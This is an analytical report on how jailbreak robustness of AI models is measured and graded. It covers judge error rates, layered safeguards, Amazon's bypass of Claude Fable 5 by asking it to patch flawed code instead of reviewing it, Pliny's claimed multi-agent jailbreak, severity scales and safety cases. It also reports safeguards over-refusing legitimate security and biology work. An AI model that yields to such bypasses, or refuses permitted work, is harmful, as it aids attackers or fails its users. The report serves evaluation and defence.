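The model was hardest to break after the first stage of training beyond the base model and became easier to break with each later stage. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten steps after the imitation stage, 67% after the preference stage and 90% after the final stage. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers may have weakened refusals, but the experiment did not test these explanations. Developers normally release the model from the last stage, so testing an earlier copy could seriously overstate the released model's protection.

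Extra safety training can also make a model harder to break with one attack but easier with another. For a safety-trained version of Qwen3 4B, the computing needed for the rewriting attack rose from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations. But the gradient-based search reached 50% success after 189 trillion operations, which it had never done on the ordinary version. The computing needed also varied about fivefold between categories of harm on the safety-trained version, so an average could hide a weak category.

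Computing power can be a misleading measure of how hard a model is to break. The gradient-based search needed 20 times as much computing against the largest Qwen2.5 model in the experiment as against the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 15 times as much computing. By the study's formula for computing use, the attacker needed only slightly more steps against the largest model. Someone who attacks a closed model through its ordinary interface pays the developer's prices and might never notice the difference in computing.

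The Tulu results cover one small model, and none of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence. The results are good evidence that later training can reduce robustness, but not that it usually does in frontier models, whose developers may add more safety training at the end.

### How judge errors add up

All of these units except careful human assessment depend on an automated judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a specialised safety classifier with three general chat models used as judges. The classifier had a precision of 0.835, meaning that 83.5% of the answers it flagged were truly harmful, and a recall of 0.974, meaning that it flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers. The chat models had similar or better precision, between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

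If these figures carried over to a system with a true attack success rate of 10%, the measured rate would be 11.7% using the classifier and less than 1% using the chat model with the lowest recall. Someone could therefore make the same system look more than ten times safer by changing only the judge.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* also does. That removes false alarms but not missed jailbreaks, so it would make the lowest chat model's figure even more misleading. A full correction also divides by recall. When testers know the share t of harmful answers that a judge catches and the share f of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, they can recover the true rate α from the measured rate m:

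α = (m − f) / (t − f)

With m at 6.7%, t at 90% and f at 5%, the true rate is 2%. When jailbreaks are rare, a small error in f changes the result a lot. With the same m and t, the true rate would be 3.1% if f were 4%, and only 0.8% if f were 6%. Testers of a well-defended model therefore need either a very accurate estimate of f or people to read every flagged answer. Reading them is often practical because there are few, but it doesn't reveal the jailbreaks the judge missed.

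*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, because repeated attempts produce more false alarms. Collecting several makes it more likely that at least one is a real jailbreak, though it helps less if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

An answer's style can also mislead a judge. Gao added harmless framing around harmful text without changing the text itself, which reversed the chat models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time. Adding a single sentence of refusal at the start reversed them 39% to 88% of the time. Style may also mislead judges more often on some models' answers than on others', so Chouldechova and colleagues advise testers to report error rates separately for each target and each attack.

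### Requests, refusals and layers

A developer who trains a model or classifier on the test requests can improve the score without improving the protection. Testers can prevent this by withholding some requests until the safeguards are final. They can also withhold some from attackers. Anthropic gives accepted participants in its biology bounty the harmful questions they have to get answered, which makes the task clear but lets them tune a jailbreak to those questions. Scoring the jailbreak on new questions would show whether it is universal.

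Withheld sets tend to be small because experts have to write and check the dangerous requests in them. If an attack fails on all 50 new requests, its true success rate on requests of that type could still be almost 6%, by the same reasoning as for a search that finds nothing.

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A 1% rate of false refusals may be acceptable if they are spread over all users, but they usually fall mostly on certain groups. For example, the blocks on penetration testing that Anthropic expects in Fable 5 affect security professionals who do this work every day, yet would barely change an average over all traffic.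 Developers should therefore also measure false refusals among the people most affected, using the same safeguard settings as in the attack test.

Testing each layer alone helps a developer find and repair weaknesses, but it doesn't give the strength of the whole system. For a model protected by refusal training and a classifier, the chance that an attack gets through is:

chance that it passes the refusals × chance that it passes the classifier, given that it passed the refusals

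If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the system misses 1% when their failures are unrelated and 10% when they miss the same attacks. Only testing the layers together can show which figure is closer. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that getting past the model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs. When a system passes flagged requests to another model, testers therefore have to record which model answered.

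If the classifier blocks every attack in a test of the whole system, testers learn nothing about how well the model itself refuses harmful requests. Those refusals would matter if someone later found a way past the classifier. Developers therefore need to test the layers separately as well as together, and to repeat the full test after changing any layer.

### What a result must state

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan for such evaluations. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to define the attacker, the harmful requests and the meaning of success before they measure anything. For others to compare a result with another one, it has to state at least:

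- the date, the exact version of the model, its settings and system prompt, and which safeguards were active
- the attackers' skill and access, and whether they adapted to the defence
- the budget in attempts, conversation turns, accounts, hours, dollars or computing, including the effort spent on searches that failed
- the number and source of the requests, and whether the developer or the attackers had seen them before
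- what counted as success, who or what judged it, and the judge's error rates on answers that people had checked
- success per attempt and per request at several budgets, with a margin of error
- the share of harmless requests that the same system refused, both overall and for professionals in the field

Testers who leave these details out can't convert their results to a common budget afterwards. In Cisco's tests of 15 models, for example, some became much easier to break over several turns of conversation, while all three Amazon Nova models became harder. No general formula could have predicted the multi-turn success rates from the single-turn ones.

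## How serious a jailbreak is: the Fable 5 shutdown

Testers can agree that a jailbreak works and still disagree about how much harm it could do. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed this way about one finding, and users everywhere lost access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

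On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter announcing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

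The Commerce Department's controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

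On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that any answers it misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic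 reports only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and has advised the government on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. According to her account, summarised in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems, but wrote patches when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. Because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 also produced code that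 demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic called this a narrow bypass that reached only routine defensive work. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If attackers could already get this help elsewhere, blocking it on Fable 5 would do little to hinder them.

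Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. She argued that defenders need a model that can repair code, explain the repair and write tests for it, and that Fable 5 had done just that. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but not uniquely good. Anthropic, however, describes Mythos 5 as more effective at this work than any other model.

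Officials were more concerned with the abilities that the safeguards restricted. An administration official told Axios that no other model posed the same threat, because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards mattered, because it might expose abilities that no other public model had. White House adviser David Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls reluctantly after Amodei refused. Nolan also cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

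Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Amazon's researchers used known flaws, so their report couldn't show whether it would. A direct test would have been to ask Fable 5 to repair code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials therefore had some reason for caution on 12 June, though a 90-minute deadline left no time to run such a test.

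The exploit demonstration also does not quite fit the description of routine defensive work. Anthropic classified exploit development as a high-risk use in the list of blocked activities it published after the shutdown, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. It classified finding flaws that other models can also find as a low-risk use, which Fable 5 blocked only as part of its safety margin. Most of what Amazon obtained was low-risk, but the demonstration seems to belong in the high-risk category, even if a weaker model could have written the exploit.

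Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not "meaningfully" fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic blocked the specific technique but acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding more restricted after 1 July and could no longer get answers to basic biology questions. By September, Fable 5.1 let any user search source code for flaws, which was much of the help that Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to get.

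The severity of the government's response is weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was, because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied that the shutdown was related to this dispute. But Kahn cites an Axios report that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", may have worsened relations.

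### Public claims in June and July

While officials and Anthropic argued over Amazon's report, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed a much broader success. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes screenshots covering sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, which Pliny said came from a method that used several AI agents. Pliny also posted Fable 5's supposed system prompt.

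Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, since the separate classifiers remained in place. It does not treat a leaked system prompt as a security problem, because it publishes its system prompts. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one. FAR.AI's test in July, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, didn't find one either. That supports Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, but a hacker who gets one harmful answer with a method tailored to that question has still found a weakness, and outsiders can't judge how serious it is from screenshots alone.

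In July, a security researcher and colleagues from the US Software Engineering Institute's CERT division described several ways to bypass the protections on Anthropic's chatbots. In December, the researcher complained that a jailbreak still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails about it, according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026). The complaint concerns Anthropic's chatbots in general, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5. Anthropic may have judged the technique too minor to fix or overlooked the emails. Without a published grade for the jailbreak, the researcher can't tell which happened, and others can't judge whether five months was too long.

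### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A few days after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft method for grading such findings, developed with partners in Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had already named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among those helping to write the draft. The five levels of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

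| Axis | What assessors ask | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | No further | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of gain | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
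| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting language models. If a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert can pick out the correct ones, its capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

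Assessors first score capability gain. If it is zero, they stop and rate the finding CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the four scores and convert the total into a level. They may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, the lack of a quick fix, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with others to do more damage.

Adding scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by some factor. If one point tripled the danger, two would multiply it by nine, whichever axes they came from. The rule about zero also fits, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no danger however many people use it. But Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit" and has not measured how much danger a point represents.

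Suppose a researcher discovers a short text that gets an imaginary model to write working exploits for unknown flaws. Assessors would grade it as follows:

1. For capability gain, they try scanners, public attack tools and other AI models on the same software, and all of them fail. Security experts confirm that the exploits work and would have taken them weeks to write. The score is 4, the maximum.
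2. For breadth, they try the text on many programs and types of flaw. It works on all of them and gets the top score. It would have scored zero if it had worked on only one flaw.
3. For ease of weaponisation, they give the text to people with no experience of jailbreaking. It works on the first try, so it gets the top score here too.
4. For discoverability, they search the web and find that someone has already posted the text on a public forum, which also earns the top score.

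The total is the highest possible, so the finding is CJS-4, and nobody can use discretion to lower it. In a similar example, Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gives CJS-0 to a database attack that common tutorials already explain (both examples from Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

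Now suppose that six months later, a free open-weight model can write the same exploits without a jailbreak. If the assessors grade the finding again, they score capability gain as zero and stop at the first step. The finding drops from CJS-4 to CJS-0, even though the jailbreak text is still on the forum and still works on the developer's model.

### When the baseline moves

Anthropic intended this effect and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

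The example makes the drop look harmless because defenders now know about Log4Shell and can patch it. When the baseline rises because other models have gained the same ability, attackers still have that ability and more of them can use it. The danger to a hospital with unpatched software may have grown, even though this jailbreak contributes less to it. The scale measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. That helps a developer decide which fix is most urgent, but a government deciding whether to warn hospitals needs to know the total danger.

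If companies count each other's jailbroken models as existing tools, the rule can also excuse all of them at once. Suppose five companies' models can all be jailbroken into writing the same kind of attack. Each company can point to the other four, score its own capability gain as zero and leave the jailbreak unfixed. Attackers would lose the ability only if all five fixed their models, but the scale would give none of them a reason to start. The least protected capable model would set the baseline for the whole industry. In July, that could have been Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI jailbroke for an average of $58.

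A rival score treats the spread of a jailbreak as a reason for more concern. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, published by a bug-bounty programme for AI, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of developers whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of models affected. The other two terms measure how well the technique works across subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. A technique that works on one of five developers' models, and on one of ten models overall, gets 0.65 points from the first two terms, while one that works on every model gets 4. On Anthropic's scale, the second technique could get the lower grade if all the models gave attackers the same help. Because the two scales measure different things, a developer that published only one score could make the same finding look alarming or trivial.

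A small disagreement about the baseline can change the grade a great deal. A simple, broad and public jailbreak's points on the other three axes count in full if assessors find even a slight capability gain, and not at all if they find none. Amazon's technique took little skill, worked on several flaws and became public within days. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, those facts don't affect the grade on its scale, which is CJS-0. If assessors had found that the technique also uncovered flaws only Fable 5 could find, the grade might have been much higher. Anthropic's scale therefore would not have settled the June dispute, but both sides could have used it to see which test to run.

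Moussouris' view that defenders need this help suggests a low grade, but she also argues that nobody could properly fix the bypass, which matches one of the listed reasons for raising a grade. The draft does not make clear whether assessors can raise a finding's grade once they have stopped at zero.

### Who sets the baseline and who can object

The draft includes examples of existing tools for assessors, but it has no appeals procedure and no designated body to decide which tools count, test them or update the list. Researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, and Anthropic reviews them. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. Officials can therefore dispute a grade with their own evidence, but a researcher who thinks Anthropic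 scored a jailbreak too low has no neutral body to appeal to. In August, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper argued that researchers lacked even a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. A low grade spares it an expensive fix and some bad publicity, and in June it might have helped keep Fable 5 on sale. Anthropic's older models can count as existing tools, so each release lowers the capability gain from jailbreaking the next model. Assessors can partly avoid these problems by settling the list of comparison tools before they see a finding and dating every grade.

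Four days before the controls ended, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed giving the job to the government. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. Testing variants might have answered the question that Amazon's report left open. CNAS proposed grading jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. Unlocks covers how dangerous the content is and whether people can already get it elsewhere. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for only one answer or keeps working throughout an AI agent's long task. That difference mattered in AISI's test of Fable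 5.

A government process would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but not the government's. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, so in June it would have been judging its own department's dispute. Publishing the tests behind each grade would help with both conflicts, as long as the details didn't help attackers.

Resilient Cyber criticises the draft from the perspective of ordinary software security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave companies a shared way to describe severity, but many used its scores alone to decide what to fix first, even though the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that considers more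 of this context.

The same weakness could affect jailbreak grades. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbroken customer service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control over a company's live systems pose very different risks, even if the technique is the same. A developer can't know everywhere its model is used, so customers would have to adjust the grade themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects most won't. Anthropic's four axes also give no points for evidence that attackers are already using a jailbreak. Assessors could raise the grade at their discretion, and Anthropic says it would respond immediately to a jailbreak that was causing devastating damage to power grids or banks. But even if officials had evidence for the reported suspicion about a Chinese-linked group, it would not have changed the calculated score.

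Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent organisation to maintain the scale, and considers the software security group OWASP the most natural choice. OWASP is already developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities, and the author discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies are also represented among the founding members, so giving OWASP the scale would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

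In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a framework that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A shared industry scale would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient method after a jailbreak becomes public, but the companies whose models are being assessed would still write the scale.

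## From measurements to a release decision

The decision to release a model depends on its residual jailbreak risk, which is the harm expected from jailbreaks once all safeguards are in place. Knowing how many hours testers need to break the model is not enough to estimate that harm, because the estimate also requires facts about attackers that no test of the model can provide.

### From attempts to harm

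The harm a model adds in a year is roughly a product of five numbers:

added harm = N × s × c × u × D

N is the number of people who seriously try to get the model's help with a certain kind of attack. Of these, a share s get past the safeguards and collect the answers they need before anyone stops them. A share c of that group have the materials and practical skill to act on the answers. For those people, u is how much the answers raise the chance of a successful attack, compared with using only the tools they already had. D is the damage one successful attack does.

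All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get the model's help with an attack, and 2% of them, or 20 people, get the answers they need. One in ten of those, or two people, can act on the answers. The answers raise each person's chance of success from 1% to 6%, so the model causes 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one every ten years. If each attack does $200 million of damage, the added harm averages $20 million a year. In the table, one number changes at a time and the others stay at the best guess.

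| Link | Best guess | Plausible range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | $10 million to $40 million |
| Share who get past the safeguards in time | 2% | 0.5% to 50% | $5 million to $500 million |
| Share of those who can act on the answers | 10% | 5% to 20% | $10 million to $40 million |
| Rise in their chance of success | 5 points | 1 to 10 points | $4 million to $40 million |
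| Damage per attack | $200 million | $50 million to $1 billion | $5 million to $100 million |

Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the result, so the most important one is the one that could be furthest from its best guess. In this case it is the share who get past the safeguards, because a universal jailbreak on a public forum could raise it from 2% to 50% overnight. The added harm then depends heavily on how long the jailbreak keeps working. If it works for a tenth of the year, the average share is 6.8% and the added harm is $68 million. If the developer fixes it within four days, the added harm is only about $25 million. An attacker who needs weeks of help would gain even less from a jailbreak that lasts only four days.

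The ranking would be different for other kinds of harm. Estimates of the damage from an engineered pandemic could easily differ a thousandfold, which would outweigh everything else in the table. If attackers can get the same help from another model, u may be close to zero.

The links also affect each other. People who get past good safeguards are probably more capable than those who fail, so a larger share of them can act on what they learn. If that share were 40% instead of 10%, the added harm in the example would be $80 million. A public jailbreak might also attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

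Attack tests inform only s, and a test that finds no jailbreak gives just an upper bound on s. Trials that compare people with and without the model can inform u and, to some extent, c. Developers have threat reports for N, but these include only the attackers somebody noticed. Developers can estimate D from past attacks, if there have been any.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole argument in a form that others can examine. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the easier kind, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The second kind applies once the model has that ability, and the developer has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

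Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to show that the expected harm stays below a stated limit.

Experts first write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A paid red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer records how many each tester has got answered over time. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it helps as much as an unguarded model's answer. Constant bans would waste the testers' time, so the developer lets them continue and adds the delay a ban would have caused to their total time. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get round the identity checks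 on new accounts.

The next step turns hours into harm. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t. The integral gives the average chance of success across novices. The developer calculates R without the model and again with the guarded model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

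Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. If a novice makes Q requests per week and needs E(r) weeks to get r of them past the safeguards, then:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The novice therefore takes longer to reach the same chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unguarded model gives a novice a 10% chance after ten weeks, and that the safeguards add 15 weeks. If 40% of novices would work for ten weeks but only 5% would work for 25 weeks, the safeguards cut the number who reach that 10% chance by a factor of eight.

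In Clymer and colleagues' scenario, the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. The red team keeps attacking after release, and the developer has a month to correct any problem that would push the risk over the limit, if necessary by restricting access. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to finish their projects.

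The argument is weakest where it relies on expert judgement. Experts estimate how many attempts there will be, how long novices will persist and how much damage will result, and they also vouch that these estimates are cautious. Large-scale attacks are too rare to check the estimates against past cases. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is usually better than none. If developers respond to this uncertainty by making every estimate very cautious, they may raise false alarms and restrict useful models unnecessarily.

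The one-month deadline is also a poor fit for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. The credential theft that Mandiant investigated took six hours. The example therefore suits a slow biological project much better than cybercrime. It also covers only novices, so a developer worried about organised groups would need a separate argument.

### Anthropic's argument in 2025

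Anthropic published an argument of this kind in May 2025, in its report on the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment safeguards. The company requires these safeguards if a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic can't rule out that it could.

Anthropic set no numerical limit because it did not think anyone could estimate this risk from solid real-world statistics. Instead, it took its standard to require identifying the most likely ways AI could help such people and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. It measured harm relative to the tools attackers had in 2023. That baseline is fixed, unlike the one in Anthropic's later severity scale for jailbreaks, so a dangerous answer still counts as harmful after capable models become widespread.

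The argument starts from Anthropic's assumption that a novice needs sustained help, and therefore needs a universal jailbreak that keeps the answers accurate. Anthropic argued that such jailbreaks were hard to find and that it would usually notice and patch public ones quickly.

The assumption about how much help a novice needs is the weakest part. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and carry it out without further help from it. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis and said its protection against them was lower. If such threats are common, a jailbreak that works for one afternoon could be enough, and fast repairs would provide little protection.

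Much of the evidence also came from earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. They stopped 98.3% of a stored set of attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1% for an older version, but stored attacks don't adapt to a new defence. Anthropic also counted the lower quality of jailbroken answers as extra protection, but later results from Zhu and colleagues cast doubt on this for newer models.

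Outsiders can't fully check the argument because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal. They also can't tell how large an obstacle must be to count as significant. A numerical limit would avoid that problem, but it would rely on inputs that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

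### After release

Far more people can attack a model once it is public, so the estimate behind the release decision starts to go out of date immediately. The danger from a new jailbreak depends on how long it works:

time exposed = time to notice + time to repair + time to deploy the repair

Anthropic researchers tested such a repair on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, which they split by date. They had language models write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days. If an attack exposed a fundamental weakness, the fix might take weeks or months.

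The repair also raised the share of harmless questions that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce the problem. Without such a correction, a developer that repairs one jailbreak after another could gradually make the model useless to biologists.

Noticing a jailbreak can take much longer than fixing it, especially if its finder keeps it secret. In 2025 Anthropic paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen keys. It also ran a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks and planned to compare its payments with what such jailbreaks were worth elsewhere. If criminals pay more, finders have a reason not to report. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice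 could afford.

A bounty can test monitoring as well as filters. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty hunters' traffic and count how many of the successful attackers the classifiers identified. This is one of the few ways to estimate how much misuse goes undetected, since the developer already knows who succeeded. Real attackers may hide better than people who expect a reward, so the estimate could be too low.

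Developers also need to repeat the tests after every change to a model or filter, including on subjects the change was not meant to affect. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the number of the expert's universal jailbreaks in biology had fallen from ten to none. The numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher, which a developer who retested only biology would have missed.

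In 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering its safeguards before releasing a significantly different model, putting a model into a new product, or offering new kinds of access, such as letting customers retrain a model. It also promised a full reassessment at least once a year. If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, a designated officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company treats a classifier outage that lets harmful answers through as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available.

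These promises are hard to verify from outside. By November 2026, Anthropic had given staff from the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Evaluators with this access could check whether monitoring works as described, which a tester with a customer account can't do. Their independence will depend partly on whether they can publish criticism and whether Anthropic can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results.

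### Standards set by others

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards does not require the difficult estimates that a safety case does. Timm and colleagues published version 1.0 in July 2026 with their comparison of four models, and it covers the same jailbreak techniques. A model meets the standard if its safeguards prevent every known or easily found version of these attacks from reliably producing usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Of the four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not meet it.

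Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure, so it is a poor reason to approve a release. FAR.AI has left adaptive attacks for later versions, and its threshold for universal jailbreaks would let a model pass even if a public technique worked on 70% of a domain's requests. Failing is more informative, and is a good reason to delay a release, because other companies already use publicly described defences that stop the attacks in the standard.

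The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a complete risk management process. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those that could pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Before putting such a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must identify and analyse the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and assess the risks again. It must also define levels of risk in advance, justify what it will accept and describe the protections each level requires.

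After release, companies must monitor their models, take account of serious incidents and run lighter tests at set points, such as after a certain time or when more users gain access. They must review their whole framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. One of the code's examples is a safeguard that has become much less effective, which could cover the publication of a universal jailbreak. Companies must send the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

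Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by recalling a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code requires protections that keep risks "acceptable", but lets each company propose what that means. This makes sense for a field without agreed measures, and the AI Office can examine the company's reasons. However, two companies could follow the prescribed steps and still accept very different risks. FAR.AI's standard gives every company the same test but covers only a small part of the risk.

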